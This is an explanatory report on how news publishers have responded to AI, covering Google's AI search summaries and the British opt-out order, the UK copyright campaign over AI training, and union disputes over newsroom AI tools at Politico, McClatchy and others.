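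Google said that its AI features send "billions of clicks to the web every week" and that half of the sites that appear in them daily get a higher click-through rate from them than from Search overall. One of the first outside checks, *Google AI CTR Was Less Than Half Of Web CTR* (Southern, 2026), reported that the rate from AI features across ten sites combined was less than half the rate from web search. In another, the publishing consultant Steven Wilson-Beales found that Google's claim about click-through rates did not hold for most of the sites he checked (*Google has revealed its AI click data. Here's what I found*, 2026). Their pages had appeared in AI answers more often than in an earlier period, but on most sites the click-through rate had fallen.

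These results do not contradict Google's, because Google counted sites, giving a small blog the same weight as a national newspaper. But even a site with a higher click-through rate from AI features than from Search overall may have lost readers. Suppose the Courier's rate is 5% from Search overall and 6% from AI features. If its rate was 10% on the searches that now trigger a summary, the summaries have reduced its readership, even though its report shows AI features doing better than Search overall.

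Google's reports cannot reveal such a loss because they do not show what would have happened without the summary. Wilson-Beales also points out that Google does not say whether AI clicks include clicks on Top Stories, a row of news headlines that can appear within a summary. If they do, the links to cited sources may perform worse than the totals suggest.

The evidence that outside pressure led Google to add the switch and the click data is strong for Britain, where a regulator ordered both. Google went beyond the order by releasing them worldwide, perhaps because a single system was cheaper or because other regulators were watching. It has also made links more prominent in its AI features, but the only evidence that pressure caused this is the timing. The order runs until October 2030, so the British controls should last longer than a voluntary concession. Users see much the same summaries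 as before.

### Why publishers stayed in

"Everyone is holding off," Chris Dicker, the chief executive of Candr Media, said in the autumn of 2026. The most common explanation was the lack of click data. Phil Andraos, the general manager of Reuters Digital, had told Digiday in June that with enough data, "we could make that decision very quickly" (*Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*). The data has now arrived, but it will probably not persuade many publishers to opt out, because they also face a collective action problem.

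Suppose the Courier competes with one other newspaper, the Eastmere Herald. Before AI summaries, searches for local news brought each paper 5,000 clicks a month. A summary now appears above the results, and clicks on the ordinary results fall by about 40%, as in Agarwal and Sen's experiment, to 3,000 for each paper. The links inside the summary bring another 500 clicks, about 8% of the new total, the same share Agarwal and Sen found. If both newspapers stay in the summary, they split the 500.

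| | The Herald stays in | The Herald opts out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The Courier stays in** | Courier 3,250, Herald 3,250 | Courier 3,500, Herald 3,000 |
| **The Courier opts out** | Courier 3,000, Herald 3,500 | 5,000 each if the summary disappears, 3,000 each if Google writes it from other sources |

If the Courier opts out alone, it loses 250 clicks to the Herald and regains none, because Google writes the summary from the Herald's article. Both newspapers would do best if both opted out and the summary disappeared. But Google could use the council's website or a national newspaper's rewrite of the story instead, and then both would be worse off than if they had stayed in. The more sources a story has, the more of them have to opt out before anyone benefits, and competition law limits how far newspapers may agree to opt out together.

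Wolters Kluwer's *AI Overviews Are Harming Competition, Letting Publishers Opt-out Won’t Help* makes the same argument against the British approach. It adds that Google may credit the wrong publisher if an outlet that has opted out sells its articles to one that has not. Agarwal and Sen agree that an opt-out alone may not solve the problem, because the summary takes most of the clicks no matter which sources it cites.

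A publisher has more reason to withhold exclusive reporting. Only the Courier has the inspection report on the footbridge, so if it withholds that article, Google may have nothing to summarize until another outlet repeats the findings. Controls for single pages could therefore be more useful than the current switch. The Courier could keep its investigations out of the summaries and leave in its weather and traffic pages, which contain nothing exclusive.

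Real publishers may have more at stake than the 250 clicks in the example. *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks* (Southern, 2026) describes a site that opted out to measure how many of its clicks came from AI features. Its ordinary listings may have gained some clicks after it opted out. A single site proves little, but a publisher that depends on advertising would hesitate to risk a fifth of its search traffic by running the same test.

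The switch also covers several features at once, so a newspaper that leaves AI Overviews must also leave the AI summaries in Discover, and many publishers now get much of their traffic from Discover. Google has reportedly threatened to exclude publishers from its trial AI deals if they opt out (Tobitt (2026), in *‘Travesty’ if publishers don’t take up chance to opt out*). If the report is accurate, excluding them might breach the order, which forbids Google to "penalise" publishers for using the switch, although the order's examples concern search rankings rather than contracts.

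The default also favors Google, because publishers are included in the summaries unless they opt out. Stuart Forrest, a former audience director at the magazine publisher Bauer Media, told Digiday that under the opposite default, Google would have to persuade publishers that taking part was worth it. Will Hayter, who oversees digital markets at the CMA, called this debate overblown and said that Google could in principle have complied either way. The order's wording does allow either default, but Google had a clear incentive to choose the one that kept publishers in.

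Some people in the industry think publishers should opt out anyway. Eugene Huang, an adviser to Prorata, told a conference in London that it would be a "travesty" if none of them did, partly because the CMA would be watching how they reacted. Prorata sells a system for paying publishers for AI answers, so it would gain if publishers were more assertive. But Huang is right about the CMA, which plans to study how many publishers use the control and whether Google signs more deals with them. It also says it may bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value". Forrest fears that Google will present a low opt-out rate as proof that publishers are content. Publishers would have a stronger case for payment terms if some of them tested the opt-out and could show that it did not help.

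The CMA was also imposing a separate rule that may do more for traffic, under which Google must rank results by "objective and non-discriminatory criteria", including in its AI features. Owen Meredith, of the *Daily Mail*, takes this to mean that a publisher's article should appear above the AI Overview when it is the most relevant result. Agarwal and Sen found that clicks fell mainly where the summary came first, so such a change could bring back readers without any publisher opting out. It is far from certain that the CMA agrees with Meredith.

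### Brussels, France and the American courts

In mid-2025, the Independent Publishers Alliance complained to the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law. The Alliance said that AI Overviews were reducing publishers' traffic, readership and revenue, and that publishers could not refuse the use of their content without leaving Google's search results, according to MediaPost's *Google Pressured By Publishers To Find AI Overviews Opt-Out*. On December 9, 2025, the Commission opened an investigation into whether Google broke competition law by using publishers' content without paying them appropriately or giving them a real chance to refuse.

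The CMA issued its order less than eight months after Google was designated in Britain. The European Commission had been investigating for almost a year by late November 2026, when Radsch listed its case as still open, along with cases in Brazil and India. The EU case is slower partly because the Commission has to establish a violation, whereas the CMA could impose rules on a designated company without establishing one. But the European investigation has covered payment from the outset, while the CMA postponed that question.

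Google's worldwide opt-out switch complicates the European complaint. Publishers can no longer say that they have no way to refuse, so they have to argue that the choice is not real, or focus on payment and lost traffic. Wolters Kluwer suggests that the Commission consider temporary limits on AI Overviews, because websites cannot compete fairly with a summary that Google places above them. Such limits would address the loss of clicks more directly than an opt-out, but they would also take a feature away from users who may like it. They would also go much further than anything the CMA has ordered.

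Google's AI search features reached France only in July 2026, and complaints followed there too. Within two months of the French launch, publishers worldwide could opt out of the summaries. British publishers had waited much longer for that option. The French complaints therefore depend less on the lack of an opt-out than the Independent Publishers Alliance's did.

In the United States, publishers have had to rely on the courts. Penske Media, which publishes *Rolling Stone* and *Variety*, sued Google in a federal court in Washington in September 2025. It argues that Google uses its power in search to make publishers supply material for AI summaries, because they depend on appearing in its search results. Jason Kint, chief executive of Digital Content Next, said in June 2026 that the case could lead to a court order giving publishers a real choice over AI training.

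Mehta said the government's case lacked a publisher's own account of the damage. Penske can supply one, and it can now also cite Agarwal and Sen's experiment. As in Europe, Google can point to the new switch in response to the demand for a choice. But the switch does not settle whether Google owes anything for the two years when publishers had no such choice, and the British order does not deal with that period either.

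## The British press campaign over copyright and AI training

The CMA could order Google to give publishers an opt-out because Parliament had already given it the power to do so. On copyright, British newspapers had to persuade ministers and Parliament. In December 2024, the government proposed to let AI developers train on copyrighted work unless its owner objected. Newspapers campaigned against the plan alongside musicians, authors and broadcasters, and in March 2026 the government stopped supporting it. The campaigners also wanted a law requiring developers to disclose what they train on, but they did not get it.

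### The proposed exception

A developer that copies articles in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a license. British law has an exception for temporary copies, such as those in a browser's cache, but only if the copies have no economic significance of their own. Another exception covers computer analysis for non-commercial research. Some developers have cited these exceptions, but neither obviously lets a company download a newspaper's archive to build a commercial chatbot. Ministers nevertheless called the law on training "disputed" in their consultation paper, *Copyright and AI* (2024). Oli Duff, the editor of *The i Paper*, thought it "disingenuous" to claim any uncertainty.

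The new exception would have allowed copying for any kind of "data mining" (the automated analysis of large amounts of material), whatever its purpose. Developers would have needed lawful access to the work and could not have republished it. Owners could have opted out, but for work published online they would have had to do so in a form that software can read. The government also wanted developers to be more open about their training material.

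The plan closely followed a 2019 European Union directive. Article 4 of the directive permits data mining of lawfully accessible works unless the owner has expressly reserved the rights, according to *How can AI and copyright co-exist?* by the law firm Simmons & Simmons. It is still unclear which kinds of opt-out count under the EU rule, and the British government promised more certainty.

Under existing law, a developer in Britain needs the Courier's permission, whereas the exception would have treated the paper as consenting unless it opted out. The Courier could have opted out for its own website with a few lines in robots.txt, which the government said it would treat as valid. It was less clear what would happen if an aggregator republished the footbridge article without those lines. Rights holders wanted an opt-out to apply to the work wherever it appeared, while developers wanted it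 to apply only where and when they collected the page. OpenAI feared that it would otherwise need a new legal review before every training run.

The British government had abandoned an earlier data mining exception almost two years before, after intense lobbying by the creative industries, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK government launches consultation on AI and copyright*.

### The shared front pages

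*News titles from Guardian to Daily Mail unite in opposition* (Maher, 2025) reported that almost every British daily newspaper wrapped its front page in the same advertisement on February 25, 2025, the last day of the consultation. The News Media Association, the publishers' trade group, organized the campaign. Under the heading "Make It Fair", it told readers that the government wanted to let technology companies use British work "without our permission or payment". A QR code linked to a page where readers could write to members of Parliament. Newspaper websites also carried the message, and weekly papers were to run it over the following week, according to ALPSP's *Make it Fair*. The *Financial Times* did not carry the advertisement on its front page, but its policy chief had already told Parliament that the plan would be "a huge mistake".

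The same day, more than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush and Damon Albarn, released a silent album. Its twelve track titles formed a sentence telling the government not to legalize "music theft". The BBC, ITN, Sky and Channel 4 sent the government a joint objection to the opt-out. In May, the News Media Association held a reception in Parliament with two broader rights-holder groups, according to the British Copyright Council's *BCC Make it Fair Campaign Rally of Parliament*.

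The exception would not have harmed all these allies equally. The *Sun* complained that creators would have to opt out "for every piece of content made". That was nearly true for photographers whose pictures appear on hundreds of other people's websites, but much less true for the *Sun*, which could have covered its own site with one file, as many newspapers already did to keep out AI crawlers. Musicians and photographers therefore had the better practical objection, and the newspapers benefited from their association with it.

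The newspapers also had money at stake. The *Guardian* and News Corp, which owns the *Sun* and the *Times*, were already selling journalism to OpenAI, and a developer that is allowed to train on articles for free has less reason to pay for them. The newspapers were using their news pages to lobby for their own income. None of the editorials that Maher quotes from that day supports the exception.

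### The transparency amendments

The government never put the exception in a bill. Opponents of the exception instead tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was already going through Parliament. In January 2025, the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber, voted for amendments proposed by Beeban Kidron, one of its members, that would have explicitly applied British copyright law to AI companies wherever they were based. The House of Commons, where the government had a large majority, removed them.

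By May, the fight was mainly about transparency. Kidron's amendment would have required AI companies to declare which copyrighted material they used. Without such a rule, the Courier may never find out whether its inspection report is in a training set. Its server logs might record a visit from a developer's crawler, but not what the developer did with the page. Paul McCartney, Dua Lipa and media industry leaders signed an open letter urging Prime Minister Keir Starmer to accept the amendment.

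The two chambers sent the bill back and forth until the Lords gave way, and it passed without an AI copyright amendment (Iu, *Government passes data bill without AI copyright amendment*). It became law on June 19, 2025, and requires ministers to publish an economic impact assessment and a report on copyright and AI within nine months. *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* (Fairhurst, 2026) describes the report as part of a compromise. Paul Clements, chief executive of the MPA, which represents music publishers, was "deeply disappointed".

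The compromise required ministers to study transparency but not to act on it. It was still useful to the campaigners, because the government now had to publish, by a fixed date, what evidence it had for its own proposal.

### What the government decided in 2026

A House of Lords committee published its findings first, on March 6, 2026. It thought weakening copyright would be a "poor bet", according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords urges UK government to protect IP against AI misuse* (2026), and it asked ministers to rule out a new data mining exception.

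Twelve days later, the UK government published its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ministers wrote that a broad exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward", citing the strong views in the consultation, gaps in the evidence, and the speed at which AI and foreign law were changing. They also declined, for the time being, to adopt an exception without an opt-out. But they offered the campaigners little new protection. They proposed best practice on transparency instead of a legal duty, and they chose not to intervene in the licensing market or change the rules for models trained abroad.

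The government has shelved the broad exception, but in its May 15 reply to the Lords committee it again declined to rule one out explicitly, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. It is also considering a narrower exception, for instance for scientific research. The government thinks this narrower exception would be unlikely to cover AI summaries of the news if it excluded general-purpose and competing uses.

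No legislation has followed, so the statutory rules on AI training are the same as they were before the consultation. The King's Speech of May 13, in which the government announces its bills, contained no AI bill, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *King's Speech 2026* (2026). In its August reply to Phelan's petition for a transparency law, *Protect creators' rights*, the government said it was still considering whether there should be one. On October 13, Caroline Dinenage, who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, wrote to a minister to ask who in government was now responsible for AI and copyright, and when the promised review of creators' control over their work would appear (House of Commons, *AI and copyright*, 2026).

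### How much the newspapers contributed

The consultation drew 11,520 responses. The UK government reported how support divided among its four options.

| Option | Share of respondents | Supporters included |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Require a license in all cases | 81% | News Media Association, *Financial Times*, UK Music, Motion Picture Association |
| Keep the law as it is | 10% | Some creative businesses, academic institutions and technology firms |
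| Exception with an opt-out | 3% | Google (with changes), the IP Federation, some members of the trade group techUK |
| Exception without an opt-out | Lowest of the four | OpenAI, Anthropic, the Startup Coalition |

The 81% is a poor guide to public opinion. Many people sent template letters written by campaigning organizations and individuals, and the government counted each one as a separate response. The figure mostly shows that the creative industries were much better organized than anyone on the other side.

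The 3% is more informative because several large developers also opposed the opt-out version. They expected that if opting out was easy, owners would withdraw so much material that the exception would have little effect. The proposal was meant as a compromise, but few of the companies it was supposed to attract wanted it, which made it much easier for ministers to abandon.

The shared front pages appeared on the day the consultation closed, so they cannot explain many of the responses. They also came after Kidron's first victory in the Lords, and the creative industries had defeated one copyright exception before "Make It Fair" existed. Dinenage named Elton John, Paul McCartney and "many high-profile authors" when recalling the government's prominent critics in an ALCS interview, *If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer* (2026).

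The newspapers brought the opposition a wider audience, and it is unusual for the *Guardian* and the *Daily Mail* to attack a government policy together. PYMNTS, citing the *Financial Times*, reported in March 2026 that ministers were reconsidering under pressure from creative professionals and media companies. There is strong evidence that the opposition as a whole changed the government's position, because the government gave it as a reason. There is little evidence of what the newspapers achieved on their own. Ministers would probably have retreated even without the front pages, because musicians and the Lords also opposed the policy and AI developers were unenthusiastic about it.

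### Whether strict copyright drives training abroad

Developers argued that Britain would lose investment if it kept its law. OpenAI told the government that it could invest in the United States because fair use protected AI development there, and that clear British rules would give companies the confidence to spend billions of pounds. The Startup Coalition, which represents young British technology companies, warned that models "will still be trained on UK data" whatever British copyright owners decided, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit. It also thought strict rules would favor the largest companies. OpenAI can easily train a model in another country, but a small British firm may not be able to afford to do so or take on the legal risk.

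One reply is that copyright is only one factor for developers, who also consider energy prices, computing capacity and other regulation. The government concluded that an exception with an opt-out "may not be decisive" for many of them. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* called the economic effect of the existing law uncertain, but allowed that it might limit growth. The *Financial Times* argued that developers need a continuing supply of good material, which copyright helps to pay for.

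The Publishers' Association, which represents British book and journal publishers, argued that a developer infringes British copyright if it trains a model abroad on protected British work without permission and then offers that model in Britain. If so, the developer could not avoid infringement by moving its training abroad. The government declined to write this into law because developers might delay releasing their models in Britain or withdraw them, and many British businesses build on those models.

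The courts may settle part of the question. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI over Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained abroad. The High Court held that a model could in principle be an infringing copy, but that Stable Diffusion was not, because it did not contain copies of the works at issue. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* by the law firm Pinsent Masons. A newspaper would have a better claim than Getty if it could prove that a model had memorized its articles. In a case against OpenAI, a Munich court treated song lyrics in a model's output as evidence that the model had memorized them.

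The developers' argument is a problem for the newspapers even if it exaggerates the investment at stake. Large AI companies told the government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. If that continues, British copyright law gives the Courier little protection against them, with or without an exception. The law matters more for British firms that fine-tune models at home, and for grounding when the system copies articles in Britain.

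### Australia and India

Australia's government made a firmer decision than Britain's, announcing in October 2025 that it would not introduce a data mining exception, though it would keep talking to the creative industries and AI companies. Publishers there can still refuse to let developers copy their work, but to be paid, a newspaper has to find a willing developer, or discover the copying and sue.

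India may take the opposite approach. In December 2025, a government department proposed a compulsory license that would let developers train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, even if the owner objected. Developers would pay royalties once they commercialized their systems. A government agency would collect the money and pass it to collecting societies, which would distribute it to owners. The consultation closed in February 2026, and India had not announced a decision when the British government described the plan that March.

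The Indian plan, like the statutory rates that Brookings proposed, would probably suit a small newspaper like the Courier better than a large publisher such as Bennett, Coleman, which already has a contract with OpenAI. Unlike the Brookings proposal, the Indian plan would not let publishers opt out and make their own deals. The British government also doubted that anyone could find a rate all sides would consider fair.

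### Whether any AI product changed

No developer seems to have changed an AI product because Britain kept its copyright law, so by the test used for the other cases, nothing changed. The campaigners prevented a new permission to train AI on copyrighted work, but the companies that would have used it were mostly training under American law anyway.

The campaign may have helped publishers get better prices, because developers still need permission to train on their work in Britain. In its response to the consultation, a year before ministers backed down, the Independent Publishers' Guild told the government that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it, so the change of policy cannot explain that figure.

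The transparency amendment would have done more, because it would have made developers publish information they now keep private. It failed partly because blocking a law is easier than passing one. Ministers who were unsure about the exception could postpone it, which kept the rule newspapers preferred, but postponing transparency gained newspapers nothing. Publishers got more from the CMA's order to Google, which did not need a new copyright law.

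Even the campaign's defensive victory may not last. In August 2026, the government still said only that it would not change copyright law unless it was confident the changes were workable and would support both the creative industries and the AI sector.

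## Journalists' unions and AI in the newsroom

Journalists' unions can limit how publishers use AI because their contracts bind the employer. In May 2026, the political news company Politico agreed to shut down one AI tool and not to revive another, after an arbitrator found that the company had broken its contract with its journalists. Unions have also won smaller concessions from the newspaper chain McClatchy over a tool that rewrites reporters' articles. But these contracts do not bind the AI developers that supply publishers, and they did not prevent McClatchy from laying off more than 90 union members in September 2026.

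### How a union contract limits AI

A publisher can change its AI policy at any time. In summer 2023, the chief executive of G/O Media, which then owned the technology site Gizmodo, said the company would not use AI to replace staff. A month later, it laid off the four people who ran Gizmodo's Spanish edition and switched to AI translation, Poynter (2023) reported. Unions therefore want AI terms in their contracts, which usually last several years.

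The NewsGuild-CWA, the largest news union in the United States, says in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* that employers must bargain over the use of AI to do its members' work. Employers do not have to accept any particular limit, however. The union's parent, the Communications Workers of America (CWA), counts 58 ratified NewsGuild contracts with AI terms. Most American journalists have no such protection, since only about one in six belonged to a union in 2022, according to a Pew survey cited in Columbia Journalism Review's *In a Volatile Landscape for AI and Labor Rights*.

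Politico's 2024 contract with the Washington-Baltimore News Guild, a branch of the NewsGuild, contains most of the common protections. Suppose the Eastmere Courier's journalists had the same terms, and the owner wanted software to summarize their footbridge investigation in 200 words.

The owner would have to give the union 60 days' notice if the software would "materially and substantively impact" the journalists' duties. The clause could force the owner to explain the tool, and the union could use the 60 days to bargain over its effects. If the two sides still disagreed at the end, the owner could go ahead with its final proposal.

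The reporter could keep their name off the summary, because Politico may not use a byline "over their protest", but the owner could still publish it. The owner would have to follow the paper's ethical standards and provide "human oversight" if it used AI to assist newsgathering.

If the owner skipped the notice, the union could file a formal complaint, called a grievance, which it must normally do within 15 business days. After two rounds of meetings, the dispute could go to an arbitrator, a private judge whom both sides help choose and whose decision is binding. The union promises not to strike while the contract lasts, so it enforces the contract mainly through arbitration.

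Contracts differ most over jobs. The table compares Politico's with that of the magazine *The New Republic*, parts of which the NewsGuild has published.

| | Politico | *The New Republic* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI to produce articles | The company "may adopt new AI technology" after notice and bargaining | Staff may use generative AI as a "complementary tool" but not as "a primary tool" |
| Layoffs | None because of AI in the first 15 months; later ones bring ten extra weeks of severance pay | AI may not cause layoffs |
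| Vacant jobs | The company will try to make any AI-related staff cuts by attrition | AI may not fill vacancies |

Under Politico's contract, the preferred way to reduce staff is attrition, which means leaving a job empty when someone quits or retires. Its journalists are therefore better protected against sudden dismissal than against a newsroom that gradually shrinks. *The New Republic*, by contrast, is not allowed to use AI to fill a job left empty this way.

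The technology publisher Ziff Davis accepted a broader rule on human review than Politico did. Politico's oversight clause refers to "newsgathering", but the Ziff Davis rule covers any content created by generative AI. "Human beings with editing responsibilities" must direct and review that content, according to Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism. Ziff Davis must also label AI-generated content in publications that carry its union members' bylines. Neither rule prevents the company from having AI draft whole articles.

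### The Politico arbitration

Politico used the first of its two tools, Live Summaries, to post AI-written coverage of the Democratic National Convention in August 2024 and the vice-presidential debate that autumn. The second, Report Builder, went live in March 2025. Politico developed it with the company Capitol AI for subscribers to Politico Pro, its service for policy professionals. Subscribers could ask about a subject and receive a report of about 500 words that cited Politico's journalists.

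NewsGuild-CWA's *PEN Guild Heads to Arbitration Today Over POLITICO's AI Violations* (2025) lists errors in Politico's AI live summaries and in the output of its Report Builder tool. One live summary used the phrase "criminal migrants", which Politico's style guide bars, and attributed political actions to the wrong people. Politico removed the errors without following its usual correction procedure. Report Builder produced text that described *Roe v. Wade*, the abortion ruling that the Supreme Court overturned in 2022, as still law, and that gave made-up lobbying causes to groups that do not exist.

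At the hearing on July 11, 2025, Politico did not defend the quality of Report Builder's output. Its deputy editor-in-chief, Joe Schatz, looked at some of the reports and said that the information "does not reflect reality". He argued that the tool was "outside the newsroom", and so not subject to the newsroom's standards, because product and engineering staff had built it and editors did not review its reports. *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn't be held to editorial standards* (Roush, 2025) quotes the testimony.

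This argument was risky for a news company. Subscribers received the reports under Politico's name, with citations to its reporters, and had little reason to care which department had built the software. If the arbitrator had accepted the argument, any publisher could have avoided an oversight clause by assigning its AI projects to engineers. But the clause mentions only the use of AI to "supplement or assist" newsgathering, and a report written from finished articles does not clearly fit that description.

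On November 26, 2025, the arbitrator ruled for the union. According to NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had launched both tools without the required notice, bargaining or human oversight. Live Summaries had appeared near the top of the homepage without human editing, and Report Builder's output contained "glaring errors". The arbitrator wrote that AI was the clear winner on speed but, as Politico had used it, could not yet match the accuracy and reliability of human work.

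The two sides then negotiated a remedy for several months. In May 2026, Politico agreed to shut down Report Builder and not to bring back Live Summaries (NewsGuild-CWA's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*). The union got more than the notice clause alone required, which would have let Politico relaunch the tools after waiting 60 days and bargaining. The oversight clause was probably the greater obstacle to relaunching, because Report Builder wrote a new report for each subscriber on demand, and having an editor check every one would have removed most of its appeal.

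There is strong evidence that the union caused this change, because the withdrawal came out of negotiations over the remedy for a breach of contract. However, the process was slow. The union says it first filed grievances in August 2024, almost two years before the final agreement. Those early grievances can only have been about the convention coverage, since Report Builder did not yet exist, but subscribers could still use Report Builder for more than a year before its withdrawal.

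Politico's owner, Axel Springer, remains enthusiastic about AI. Its chief executive, Mathias Döpfner, has told staff that "you only have to explain if you didn't use AI", according to MediaPost's *AI Fail*. The Politico contract expires on January 31, 2027, and the right to take disputes to arbitration ends with it, so the union will have to win these protections again.

### The "News, Not Slop" campaign

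On December 1, 2025, the NewsGuild announced the Politico ruling and launched a national campaign called "News, Not Slop" ("slop" is a common term for low-quality AI-generated material). The campaign began with a week of social media posts, a petition for readers and an online town hall, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *Standing Up to Protect Journalism from AI Slop* (2025). Reuters journalists planned to hand out flyers at a company conference in New York, and staff at Business Insider planned a rally outside its headquarters.

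The campaign's main aim was to have a human "behind the journalism". The demand is popular and easy to explain, but it can mean anything from a reporter writing every sentence to an editor glancing at a machine's draft, so the unions had to define it separately in each contract. No publisher seems to have cited the campaign as a reason for changing a product. The campaign probably helped most by drawing attention to local disputes, which gave employers more to lose from a public fight.

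### McClatchy's rewriting tool

McClatchy owns about 30 newspapers, including the *Miami Herald* and the *Sacramento Bee*. In early 2026, it began using what it calls a content scaling agent, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. An editor gives the tool links to one or more McClatchy articles and chooses up to five target audiences. The tool then writes a new version of 200 to 1,500 words, a bulleted summary, a video script, or an explainer with phrases chosen for Google. According to TheWrap's *'More Stories, More Inventory'*, the tool reduced a *Herald* article of nearly 1,100 words about the future of the customer weighing scales at Publix supermarkets to a 212-word list that linked to the original.

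Reporters had already seen an AI rewrite remove a local detail from a story. *The News Tribune* in Tacoma had run a story about Buddy, a golden retriever who rode in a motorcycle sidecar. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026), an AI version left out that Buddy lived in nearby Gig Harbor. The new version suited a national audience better, but it was no longer really local news.

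The reporters objected most to the use of their names. Thirty-one of the 35 members of the *Bee*'s union told management on March 27 that they would withhold their bylines from the tool's stories, as their contract allowed. "We don't want the public to think we have anything to do with it," the investigative reporter Ariane Lange said in TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. Five days later, the executive editor confirmed that the paper would not add reporters' bylines to those stories.

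The same tool carried different labels at different McClatchy papers that spring.

| Newspaper | Reporters' position | Credit on the AI version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Centre Daily Times*, Pennsylvania | No union | "Reporting by" the original reporter, "produced with AI assistance" |
| *Miami Herald* | Contract gives reporters some control over bylines | "Produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter |
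| *Sacramento Bee* | Contract lets reporters withhold bylines | "Edited by" an editor, "produced with AI assistance" |

All three papers had the same owner and used the same software, so this is unusually good evidence that the contracts made a difference. McClatchy's explanation also supports this. Kathy Vetter, its chief of staff for local news, told employees in March that the company would use reporters' names wherever their contracts did not let them refuse. Where reporters could refuse, it would publish the rewritten stories anyway, but "they're not going to get credit for it".

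The unions in Miami, Sacramento and Kansas City also filed grievances, claiming McClatchy had failed to give notice of a major technological change. No outcome seems to be public. At the *Charlotte Observer*, the two sides established that reporters did not have to use the tool.

McClatchy was still negotiating a contract with a union that represents the *Idaho Statesman* and papers in Washington State. The union had proposed that the company publish nothing created by generative AI without human direction and editorial review. McClatchy crossed out the sentence and suggested that the rule cover only content "substantially" created by AI. By April, the two sides had a tentative agreement that barred McClatchy from making deepfakes of reporters and required human involvement when AI content relied "substantially" on a reporter's work. The union had accepted the word "substantially", which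 is vague enough that the two sides may well have to argue over it later.

The dispute also brought the union new members. After McClatchy put their bylines on AI-written stories, all seven journalists at the *Centre Daily Times* asked the company to recognize their union, and it agreed to let a third party check their signed union cards (NewsGuild-CWA's *Journalists rapidly unionize after Pennsylvania newsroom rolls out AI*).

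But control over bylines did not protect jobs. On September 10, 2026, McClatchy laid off more than 90 NewsGuild members at 17 publications, about 40% of the members it employed, according to NewsGuild-CWA's *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (2026). Mills Rodrigo (2026) reported in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* that the *Idaho Statesman* lost 10 of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors.

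It is hard to say how many of these jobs McClatchy cut because of AI. In November, executives presented an AI-focused plan called Project Catalyst and told staff that paid digital subscriptions had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39% (Abu-Fadel (2026), in *McClatchy unveils Project Catalyst AI strategy after newsroom layoffs*). A company losing readers that fast might have cut jobs even without AI. Every clause that forbids layoffs caused by AI has this weakness, because the employer can usually point to another cause.

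### Disputes at four other publishers

On September 30, 2026, members of the *Seattle Times* union picketed the newspaper at lunchtime. *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* (Kaste, 2026) reports that the company had agreed that AI would not interview sources or write stories. The union wanted a guarantee that AI would not replace any newsroom job, because the company's promise left out copy editors, photographers and others. At the time, the newspaper was suing OpenAI over the use of its journalism.

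*Forbes* journalists ratified their first contract on September 1, after more than four years and two work stoppages. The company agreed to raises of 4%, 3% and 3%, a one-year right of recall for laid-off staff, and a firewall between the editorial and business sides. The highlights in NewsGuild of New York's *NYGuild-represented Forbes journalists win first contract* (2026) do not mention AI. The contract also requires "just cause" for dismissals, but such protection normally covers discipline rather than layoffs, so it would not help much if software took over someone's work.

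The *New York Times* union used the newspaper's 175th anniversary gala on September 17 to demand AI protections and lower health care costs. *New York Times Staffers Protest 175th Anniversary Gala* (Katz, 2026) reported that members gave flyers to guests while a truck with a digital billboard showed their messages nearby. Neither side seems to have announced a concession on AI since. The newspaper's technology workers had earlier struck for eight days and won a contract that set up a committee to discuss generative AI. The committee meets twice a year if the union asks, and those workers can use it to raise problems but not to stop the newspaper from using a tool.

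The dispute at Reuters came closest to a long strike. In November 2026, after about a year of talks, its journalists authorized what would have been their first open-ended strike since 1980 (Culpepper, 2026, *Reuters journalists authorize strike amid concerns over AI protections and wages*). The two sides reached a tentative agreement on December 7, and the union did not strike. The deal raises wages by 12% over three years and adds "new guardrails on AI" (Lindsay, 2026, *Reuters Union Averts Strike With Tentative Contract*). The strike threat probably helped, since the union had complained a year earlier that Reuters was refusing strong language on AI. How much Reuters conceded on AI depends on the wording of the guardrails.

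### Whether the limits slow useful tools

Publishers argue that they cannot sensibly set fixed rules for a technology that changes every few months. "It's just too soon to know exactly where these tools will end up," ProPublica, the nonprofit investigative newsroom, told Columbia Journalism Review. It was therefore wary of making commitments in a multiyear contract and refused to ban AI-related layoffs. Its journalists walked out for a day. ProPublica did promise not to use AI to create digital replicas of their work.

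McClatchy makes a more commercial argument. Its vice president of local news, Eric Nelson, told staff that "we need more stories and we need more inventory", and said that some AI versions had done better than the originals. The company also says the tool leaves journalists more time for original reporting. If the company is right, a struggling newspaper that agreed to a notice period or a right to refuse would lose readers it badly needs.

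The unions reply that they want conditions on AI, not a ban. In The Stranger's *The McClatchy News Group Is Pushing AI*, Kristine Sherred, a food reporter at *The News Tribune* and a union leader, said she understood why struggling newspapers wanted to use AI, but the way McClatchy was experimenting with it had not inspired confidence. Michael Lycklama, who chairs the *Idaho Statesman*'s union, said staff got no answer when they asked how the company knew its tools were working. Ariel Wittenberg, who chairs Politico's union, finds AI useful for transcription and large datasets. In Reuters Institute's *Like nailing jell-o to a wall*, she argued that news organizations mistakenly think they are competing with technology companies, when readers come to them for accuracy.

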